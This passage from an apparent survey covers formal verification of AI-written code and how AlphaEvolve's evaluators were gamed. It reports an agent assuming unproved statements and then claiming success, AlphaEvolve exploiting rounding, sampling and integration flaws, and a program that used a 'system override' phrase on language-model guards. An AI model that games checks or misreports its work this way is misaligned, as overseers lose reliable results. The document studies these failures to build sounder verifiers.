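4. A proof that a checker accepts covers every input.
5. So coding benchmarks should include tasks on which models must prove programs correct.

They don't want to abandon tests, and they don't claim that all software can be verified today.

To show that the idea could work for real software, they wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's own tests.

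| Library | What the faulty code did | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Classified x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of fourth powers | All terms of an accepted equation have the same power |
| SymPy | Compared possible derangements with the sorted list instead of the original | No item of an accepted derangement keeps its original place |
| scikit-learn | Copied the same starting weights into both rows of a table | One row is the negative of the other |
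| scikit-learn | Returned a single number instead of a one-item list when the data had one feature | The result is always a list |
| Astropy | Recognised a file with the wrong extension as an astronomical image because of an unrelated argument | Given only a file path, the extension decides |
| Astropy | Crashed when only the first of two datasets had a mask | Every combination of masks gives a result |

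Amrollahi and colleagues proved that the corrected code meets each specification and the faulty code doesn't. The six formalizations are short, with a median of 28 lines, but they describe simplified Lean models of the functions, not the Python code. The researchers chose these six from about twenty attempts.

Each specification was also written after its bug was known. Someone who knows that x⁴ + y² = c causes trouble can catch the bug with one extra test, though the specification also rules out every other mixture of powers. The six cases show that such properties can be stated briefly, but not that anyone would have thought of them before the bugs appeared.

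### How often models could prove their own programs correct

Amrollahi and colleagues also measured how often models can prove that their own programs are correct. They used Verina's 189 tasks and 153 tasks from VeriBench, a similar collection. For each task, a model wrote a program from a specification. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and saw Lean's error messages after each one. If every attempt failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove the program wrong by finding an input on which it violated the specification.

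| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 0.7% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 59.8% | 38.6% | 53.4% | 28.1% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 39.9% | 4.2% | 34.0% |
| Did not compile | 19.6% | 20.9% | 23.8% | 37.3% |

The 59.8% includes correct programs for which the model couldn't find a proof, so it isn't the share of programs that the tests wrongly accepted. Amrollahi and colleagues think that most programs in this group are correct, as were all the ones they inspected. The models may also have failed to find inputs that would reveal a bug, so the zeros don't show that the tests made no mistakes.

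Of the 142 Verina programs by Opus 4.6 that passed the tests, the model proved 29 correct, about a fifth. A better prover would raise this share even if the programs and the tests stayed the same. The experiment therefore measures how often the model failed to prove a program correct, not the error rate of the tests.

Newer results suggest that the models' limited ability to write proofs explains most of the gap. In the closest comparison, *P³* (2026), models also wrote both the program and the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of Verina's tasks with ordinary Lean tools, and 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together.

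Proving statements about existing programs has been even more successful. In December 2025, before the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that the company's prover had settled 183 of Verina's 189 statements about the reference programs, proving 160 and refuting 23. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues settled all 189 with EasyProver, which runs many copies of a Claude model in parallel (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*). The same month, Serbanuta and colleagues proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 problems in VeriContest, a collection of competitive-programming problems in Rust. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

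Amrollahi and colleagues expected stronger provers to narrow the gap and wanted to encourage that research. But the speed of progress weakens two of their premises. General-purpose models became good at program proofs while the best-known coding benchmarks still relied on tests, so developers apparently didn't need proof-based benchmarks as an incentive. And Verina can no longer rank the strongest provers, just as saturated test-based benchmarks can't rank the strongest coding models. Every accepted proof is still valid, but the benchmark needs harder tasks.

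Ganguly and colleagues built such tasks from LeetCode programming problems. A model writes a Rust solution, software translates it into Lean, and another agent writes statements about the translation. Proofs are harder here because the programs use fixed-size numbers, so a proof must show that no step produces a number that doesn't fit. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, including 66.7% of the statements about easy problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

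### Correct programs that the checker rejects

A user who accepts only proved programs has to discard correct ones that lack a proof. In spring 2026, such a user would have discarded most of the working programs that models wrote for Verina. This is a much weaker objection to demanding proofs of small functions now that such a proof costs about a dollar.

Verification tools also restrict what programmers can write. Ganguly and colleagues had to exclude problems that need hash tables, a common structure for looking things up quickly. Serbanuta and colleagues replaced hash tables with simple lists in two programs, because the standard version would have brought unproved assumptions into Lean. The new programs return the same results but can be slower, because searching a list takes longer as it grows.

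### Specifications that are as hard to write as programs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write each part of a verified program. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.51% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.16%, an acceptable proof for 13.82%, and all three for 6.76%. The proof result has since improved greatly, partly because newer systems can revise a proof after the checker rejects it. The checker is less help to a model writing a specification from a description, because it can't determine whether the specification matches what the user meant.

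In a newer version of *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru et al., 2026), agents receive a Python program and must state and prove suitable theorems about it. Two of the agents produced Lean files that always compiled, but their theorems rarely matched those written by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, no system scored above 0.156 for matching theorems. A language model assigned these scores, and a separate check of a similar automatic judge found only moderate agreement with human raters, so the figure is rough.

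How hard a specification is to write depends on the program. In Verina, the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. But a specification can also be simpler than the program because it never has to run quickly. One Verina task asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers one can pick from a list, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the last. Its specification considers every selection, keeps the increasing ones and takes the greatest length. This defines the answer clearly, though it would be far too slow to run as a program on a list of 100 numbers, which has 2¹⁰⁰ selections.

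Amrollahi and colleagues reply that experts need to write a benchmark's specifications only once and can then use them to evaluate every future model. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but it doesn't help a company whose thousands of functions each need a different specification.

### Defects that escaped proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a large attempt to have AI agents write verified security software. The agents used SPARK, a programming language with its own verification tool, to write encryption code, network software and a messaging client. The tool checked 49,280 proof obligations. A human supervisor gave general directions but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

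Two serious defects passed every proof:

- FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The agent's version always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest setting and wrong for the larger ones. Published test cases for the larger settings exposed the error.
- In SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, both sides compute encryption keys from several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the other side ran OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

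For both pieces of software, the agents had proved only that certain run-time errors, such as numbers going out of range, could not occur. The proof tool was a complete verifier for that property, but it accepted a program that implemented SSH incorrectly, as a partial verifier of SSH correctness would.

A stronger specification could have caught the swapped values, but only if it stated the right order. If the agent had misread the standard and written the same mistake into the specification, the proof would have succeeded. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written ones, so that agents don't have to translate the written ones.

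The proofs left out some important properties. Encryption code can return the right result and still reveal a secret key through small differences in its running time. Philipp used measurement tools to look for such differences in some of the code, but measurement can miss leaks that a proof would rule out. The proofs cover only the source code, so a compiler bug could still introduce an error. The supervisor also wanted the messaging client to have a smooth and visually acceptable interface, and no proof obligation expresses that.

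The agents also tried to get around the proofs. In an early version, one agent used a command that makes the tool assume a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the command, but the agent then excluded many parts of the code from checking. Philipp could not ban this automatically, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. These tricks resemble the `sorry` placeholder in Lean.

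Despite these problems, Philipp estimates that the method took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. The estimate is rough because it rests on this single comparison.

### How researchers test specifications

Testing a specification on outputs known to be wrong can reveal gaps in it. For the list function at the start of this section, Ye and colleagues use the wrong results [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], each of which violates a different clause of the postcondition. If the second clause were missing, [2, 2, 4, 5] would pass and reveal the omission.

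Xie and colleagues did this on a large scale for VeriContest, mostly by introducing mistakes into correct programs and collecting the wrong outputs. This is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a test suite, and it exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

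Xie and colleagues call a specification *complete* if no wrong program satisfies it, which is the condition written earlier as S inside G. Ye and colleagues call the same property *soundness*. Like any test suite, a collection of wrong outputs can reveal violations of this condition but can't prove there are none.

A prover can also find mistakes by refuting the claim that a program meets its specification. One Verina task asks for the k most frequent numbers in a list. Harmonic's prover found that the reference program violated the postcondition on [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2, where 4 and 1 are equally frequent. The postcondition required a particular order for ties, which Harmonic considers a mistake. A refutation shows only that the program does not meet the specification, so someone still has to decide which is wrong. *WybeCoder* (2026) lets an agent prove the stronger claim that no program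 could satisfy the specification.

In *CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 problems in Lean, a model writes a specification from a description in ordinary language, then has to prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. If the hidden specification is right, this is a very strong check, because equivalent specifications accept exactly the same programs.

However, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*) found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 hidden specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification required the input to be valid and the output to be right, when it should have required the output to be right whenever the input is valid. No program can guarantee that its input is valid, so even a correct program fails the faulty version. Other errors made specifications so weak that agents could prove wrong programs correct.

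Comparing a specification with a correct reference can still reject good work. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the description doesn't mention empty lists. One specification might require 0 for an empty list, while another allows any answer. Both are reasonable, but they aren't equivalent. Sosso and colleagues judged that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the problems over several runs, but it could prove equivalence for only 41.6%. The comparison can also accept bad work, because two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

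People have to read a description to decide what it means, but they miss many errors. People had written and reviewed CLEVER's specifications, and half of them were wrong. At least two of Verina's developers had reviewed each task before Harmonic's prover refuted 23 of the 189 statements. Human experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications before the wrong outputs exposed the 60 gaps.

Proving programs correct does not reliably reveal errors in their specifications. In the CLEVER audit, proofs exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents found a program that satisfied the flawed specification. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed more flaws, because an agent then had to explain why they differed.

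### Whether verifiers must keep changing

*The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind the Qwen language models, argues that no fixed reward will remain effective as models improve. People often can't say everything they want until they see an output that gets it wrong. Any verifier therefore captures only part of their intent, and training teaches the model to exploit whatever the verifier misses. The Qwen team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

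The team thinks a verifier should be cheap enough for training, reflect what users want, and be hard for a model to exploit. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to fool, and expert reviewers are too slow and expensive for large-scale training.

The team's experiments support this argument for tests. In one experiment, they filtered out training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored how the agent reached its solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

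The argument is weaker for proof checkers. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem as support, but the theorem allows for complete verifiers, as we saw earlier. The three clauses about removing an element from a list will rule out wrong programs from any future model, so nobody has to rewrite that specification as models improve.

The argument does apply to incomplete specifications, which evidence from CLEVER and VeriContest suggests are common. It also applies to the rules around the checker, as when Philipp banned one trick and the agent found another. For properties that nobody can state formally, such as whether an interface looks good, developers have to rely on the kinds of verifier the Qwen team studied.

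Most of the impressive results on program proofs come from benchmarks that supply the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues also verify software for customers, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch, and they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to that work.

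## Where AlphaEvolve's evaluators fall

AlphaEvolve's users also have to write their own specifications, but as programs that return a score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system as a combination of language models and automated evaluators. An evaluator can be as strict as a proof checker or as loose as three unit tests, depending on what it measures and how.

### A loop of rewriting and scoring

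Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how the system works:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The highest-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

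AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used the same loop but evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and took millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. Each program runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. The evaluator scores only the object. Since each program can try millions of objects, even rare flaws in the evaluator matter.

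The definitions of complete and partial verifiers carry over to scores. Suppose higher is better, and read a score of s as the claim that the object's true value is at least s. The evaluator is complete if it never reports more than the true value. It is partial if it never reports less but sometimes reports more. AlphaEvolve's uses fall into four groups:

| What the user wants | Example | What a good score establishes |
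|---|---|---|
| A finite object with exact properties | Points on an integer grid | The object has the reported value |
| An object described by real numbers | A polygon with equal distances | Depends on how the evaluator handles rounding and sampling |
| A construction for every n | Small sets with lines in every direction | The construction works for the tested n |
| A better engineering design | A job scheduler for data centres | The design did well in tests or simulations |

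### Exact finite objects

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications of numbers, one fewer than the 49 in Volker Strassen's method. Such schemes save multiplications by adding some numbers first, a trick that also works for complex numbers. The product of a + bi and c + di is ac − bd + (ad + bc)i, which seems to require four multiplications. Three are enough, because

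(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc.

Expanding the left side proves this for all values of a, b, c and d at once.

A program can check a matrix scheme in the same way. Each of the 16 entries in the result has a coefficient for each of the 256 products of an entry from the first matrix and an entry from the second, so the program compares 4,096 coefficients. In a correct scheme, 64 of them are 1 and the rest are 0. If the program uses exact arithmetic, the check is a complete verifier for the claim that the scheme correctly multiplies any two 4 × 4 matrices.

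Checking that AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme is correct doesn't establish that it is useful. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, notes that the scheme multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Since each complex multiplication takes three real ones, the scheme could need as many as 144 real multiplications. Applied recursively to large n × n matrices, it takes about n^2.792 steps. The best methods known in theory take about n^2.37 steps but are completely impractical.

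Sets of points on an integer grid are just as easy to check. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The best known set had 110 points. The researchers who found it suspected that 112 were possible but searched for months without finding such a set. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues had suggested what symmetries to look for. A program verifies the set by confirming that, for each point, the squared distances to the other 111 are all different. Squared distances on the grid are whole numbers, so the check has no rounding error.

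With the help of a theorem, a single finite object can also settle a claim about infinitely many cases. For example, the differences between members of {0, 1, 4, 6} include every whole number from 1 to 6. The square of the set's size divided by n, the largest number covered, is 16/6, or about 2.67. Mathematicians want to know how small this ratio can get. They have proved that the smallest ratio for each n approaches a limit as n grows, and that any single set's ratio is an upper bound on this limit. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390, but only after the researchers had given it code for a known family of sets.

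Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve in a similar way in theoretical computer science. AlphaEvolve found combinatorial structures that improve results on how hard certain optimization problems are to solve even approximately.

None of these evaluators can show that no better object exists. AlphaEvolve raised the number of unit spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, but the best proven upper limit is 868. Georgiev and colleagues could not use AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper limits.

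AlphaEvolve also found no counterexample to several well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about the zeros of polynomials, but a failed search doesn't prove them.

### Points that almost coincide

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Computers usually round real numbers to about 16 digits, so a test for exact equality could reject a valid counterexample. The first version of the evaluator therefore accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve responded by placing many of the points in almost the same location.

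To see why this works, suppose two vertices p and q are at most δ apart, and let v be any other vertex. No side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined, so

|vp| ≤ |vq| + |qp| ≤ |vq| + δ.

Swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two distances from v differ by at most δ. An evaluator with tolerance δ therefore treats four vertices within δ of each other as equidistant from every other vertex.

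This evaluator wrongly accepts an octagon whose vertices lie on a circle, with four within δ of each other at the top and four within δ of each other at the bottom. From each vertex, the distances to the four at the opposite end agree to within δ. However, a second circle centred on that vertex can cross the first at most twice, so no more than two of the four distances are exactly equal. A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because AlphaEvolve can move the vertices closer together.

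Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by scaling every polygon to the same diameter and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Suppose the circle has diameter 1 and neighbouring vertices at each end of the octagon are a small distance s apart. The largest and smallest of a vertex's four distances then differ by about 2s² to 4.5s², depending on the vertex, so after dividing by s² the score hardly changes as s shrinks. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

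A tolerance is harmless if a theorem connects the approximate object to an exact one. For the 593 spheres, the score was the total distance by which the spheres overlapped, and a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

One way to complete such a proof is to scale up the centres' coordinates and round them to whole numbers. Suppose any two of the rounded points are at least as far from each other as either is from the origin. In the triangle they form with the origin, the side between them is then the longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Two unit spheres that touch a central unit sphere don't overlap if their directions are at least 60° apart. Checking all 175,528 pairs of points requires only whole-number arithmetic.

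### Conditions that hold only where the evaluator looks

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem. One cause was a "leaky verifier" that checked conditions such as positivity only at separate points, although they had to hold everywhere. Suppose an evaluator checks that a function isn't negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes, because it is zero or positive at all these points, but at 0.15 it equals −0.0025.

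Evaluators that estimate integrals numerically have a similar weakness. A program often estimates the area under a curve from its height at certain points, so a curve with narrow spikes at those points seems to have a large area when the real area is tiny. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration and earned impossibly high scores.

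For related problems, they allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. One such problem is to minimize the peak of a function's convolution with itself, relative to the square of the function's integral. (The convolution measures how much the function overlaps with a reversed copy of itself as the copy slides past.) For a step function, the graph of the convolution consists of straight segments, so an evaluator can find the peak without sampling error by computing the value at each of the finitely many corners. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.50992 to 1.5032. However, the evaluator rejects every function that isn't a step function, including any that would do better.

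Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. For one problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A user could search with the fast evaluator and check the best results with the slow one, but if the search exploits rounding errors, all of those results may fail the check.

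### Giving credit only for what is proved

The goal of the moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposes a path, which is a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator starts with a sofa that fills the corridor and cuts away everything that would leave the corridor along this path.

If the evaluator checked only the listed positions, AlphaEvolve could cheat by listing one position before the corner and one after it. A rectangle 1 wide and 100 long fits in both places, so it would score 100, although no sofa with an area above about 2.2195 can get round the corner. This evaluator would be partial, because a sofa that can get round the corner fits at every listed position, but so do some sofas that can't.

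Conservative scoring credits an output only with what holds in the worst case. Suppose the evaluator divides the sofa into small cells, with every point of a cell within a distance r of its centre. Suppose also that no point gets more than ε from where it started during a step between listed positions. If a cell's centre is at least r + ε from the nearest wall at every listed position, the whole cell stays inside the corridor throughout the journey. The total area of such cells is a proven lower bound on the sofa's area.

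Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for a three-dimensional version of the problem, in which the corridor turns twice in different planes. They smoothed each path into very small steps and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor. They proved that AlphaEvolve's best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 and estimate its actual volume at 1.84. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of 1.77. On the original problem, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the optimal sofa.

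The repaired evaluator no longer accepts too much, but it now accepts too little because it gives no credit for cells that barely clear the wall. Shrinking the cells and steps reduces this loss but makes the evaluator take longer to run.

Interval arithmetic deals with rounding in the same way. The computer stores each number as an interval that is certain to contain the true value, such as 1.414 to 1.415 for √2. Each calculation produces an interval wide enough to contain the true result, and the evaluator accepts that a distance is at least 2 only if the lower end of its interval is at least 2.

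This method works well for inequalities but not for equalities. Two intervals can show that two distances differ, but they can't show that the distances are equal unless each interval has shrunk to a single number. In Erdős's polygon problem, an evaluator that relied on such intervals would reject every polygon, including a real counterexample.

One solution is to restrict the objects so that exact arithmetic is possible. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of points and lines in which many points lie on many lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. An exact test can then determine whether a point is on a line. But as they note, some arrangements are impossible on an integer grid.

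The other solution is to prove that an exact object exists near the approximate one. For example, seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other, but only if 21 distances are exactly right. In two hours, AlphaEvolve reduced the total squared error to about 10⁻²³, which was small enough for known methods to turn the approximation into a proof. To stop AlphaEvolve from exploiting nearly parallel cylinders, the evaluator required the cylinders to touch within a cube of side 100. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests but doesn't prove that eight is impossible.

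### Constructions tested on some values of n

Mathematicians often want a construction that works for every n, or at least for infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that take n as an input, then averaged each program's scores over a range of values. However strictly the evaluator checks each value, it is only a partial verifier of the general claim because it tests only some values of n.

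Researchers applied AlphaEvolve to Kakeya sets. The points in these sets have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, as on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For p = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions with 25 parallel lines in each, so a program can verify that a proposed set is a Kakeya set by examining 775 lines.

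AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is slight.

Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, then derived the formula for the size and a proof that the construction works. The researchers gained some confidence in the proof by comparing the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. This check was partial, because a faulty proof can produce a formula that matches at those primes. To be certain, they had AlphaProof turn the written proof into a Lean proof, which covers all of the infinitely many primes in the claim.

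This process broke down in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found another construction, but its size depends on the number of points on certain elliptic curves, which varies irregularly from one prime to the next. There was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers had to check Deep Think's proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction also turned out to be very similar to a published one that they had not given AlphaEvolve.

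An Olympiad problem from 2025 shows how a program can do well on the tested values and badly on others. The task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up, which is 2,112 for n = 2,025. The prompt asked for a construction that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. The researchers plotted one program's results for all n, and it performed inconsistently on the other values. AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores, so asking for a general construction in the prompt did not affect which programs it kept.

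### Schedulers, circuits and simulated guards

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists AlphaEvolve's engineering uses as data-centre scheduling, matrix-multiplication code, circuit design and improving compiler output. Google reported gains that Davis calls impressive, including a 0.7% improvement in the use of computing resources, a 1% reduction in the training time of its Gemini models, and speed-ups of 32% and 15% elsewhere.

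An engineering evaluator usually has to check that a new design still works and is better than the old one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, describes an evaluator that compiles each program and keeps only correct ones with high scores. If "correct" means that the program passed some tests, the evaluator can still accept a program that fails on untested inputs. For some circuits, a SAT solver can provide a complete check by proving that the old and new versions give the same output for every input.

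It is harder to prove that the design is better. A scheduler that does well in a simulation based on last month's jobs may do worse on next month's. Even direct measurements can mislead when AlphaEvolve selects the best of many candidates, because the winner may just have happened to run fast when it was timed. Timing it again corrects for this.

Developers of similar systems often leave out such checks. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for ranking and recommendation. None of the developers compared their system's results with those of a random search that used equal resources, and none reported how much results on a held-out test set varied between runs.

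AlphaEvolve can also exploit a simulator directly, as Georgiev and colleagues found with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors with different prizes, the largest being $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings.

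AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy scored only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer its complicated questions. AlphaEvolve then tried other wordings, and one program scored the full $110 by telling the guard that a system override now required it to tell the truth. A real liar would have ignored this. The evaluator was therefore neither complete nor partial, since it underrated a correct strategy and gave full marks to a trick.

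### Google's advice to users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve's users about three risks. If a score combines several goals, AlphaEvolve may improve the easiest and ignore the others. It may break a constraint if the penalty for doing so is too small. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return inflated scores, for instance by exploiting rounding or leaked test data.

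The guidance recommends larger penalties for broken constraints. If breaking a constraint by one unit adds 5 to the score and the penalty is 3, the score still rises by 2. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a problem about choosing as many whole numbers up to N as possible so that every pair meets a condition. The score was the fraction of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that failed the condition. The fraction can't exceed 1 and each failing pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid.

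Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit, such as 0.8 to a program that passes four of five tests. Rejecting such programs outright would leave the search no way to distinguish near misses from other failures. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touched. Partial credit does not harm the final result if the user applies a strict check before accepting it.

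Google Cloud also lists ways to detect cheating:

- Search the program for commands that could reach the operating system or inspect other code.
- Confirm that nothing has changed outside the part AlphaEvolve may edit.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Be suspicious if it finishes within microseconds, since it may have stored the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.

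These checks detect only known tricks, so a program that passes may still use an unknown one. Some can also reject legitimate programs, such as a search that uses random numbers and gives different results on two runs, or a program that uses a simple formula and finishes in microseconds.

Keeping the scoring code secret is useful only if the code has weaknesses. In the isosceles-triangle problem, a search program can safely call the scoring function millions of times, because the only way to get a high score is to find a large set of points that form no isosceles triangles.

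### Results and doubts

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems, usually by a small amount, matched them on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas AlphaEvolve took a day or two.

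When Davis wrote his comments in June 2025, Google had published only 13 of the more than 50 problems given to AlphaEvolve, the ones on which it had beaten earlier results. He asked for the full list and for information about the human effort and computing involved. That November, Georgiev and colleagues published a paper that meets much of this request, since it also describes the failures.

It is still unclear how much of the credit belongs to AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and the scores that best led to valid solutions. Writing a good evaluator can therefore require research of its own.

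Davis also questioned whether the results matter to mathematicians. Going from 592 to 593 spheres narrows the gap to the proven limit by only 0.36%, and he found the methods behind the earlier records more interesting. An evaluator can confirm that the spheres fit, but it can't determine whether the arrangement leads to new ideas.

A result from January 2026 suggests that AlphaEvolve's programs can sometimes lead to new ideas. Mathematicians asked it to maximize a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. When the number of cards was a power of two, its program shrank from about 50 lines to five. The mathematicians studied the short version and discovered that it built high-dimensional cubes, a pattern nobody had noticed in 50 years, according to Quanta Magazine. The score did not reward finding cubes, so people had to recognise the pattern.

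Other researchers have reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance with open software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on OpenEvolve, another open version, to find tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A program can check such tables exactly.

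*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that, for $28, broke ten records listed on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known circle packings. The system is a single Python script that makes one language-model call per round, and a separate verifier checks the packings. Georgiev and colleagues also beat a published bound for a few dollars by running their cheapest model many times. The model doesn't have to be very good if a reliable evaluator discards its bad suggestions.

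Google has since combined this kind of optimization with formal proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how teams of AI agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents, based on Gemini 4, also proved the algorithms correct in Lean. Such a proof prevents an agent from gaining speed by giving up correctness, as long as the formal statement describes what the algorithm should compute.
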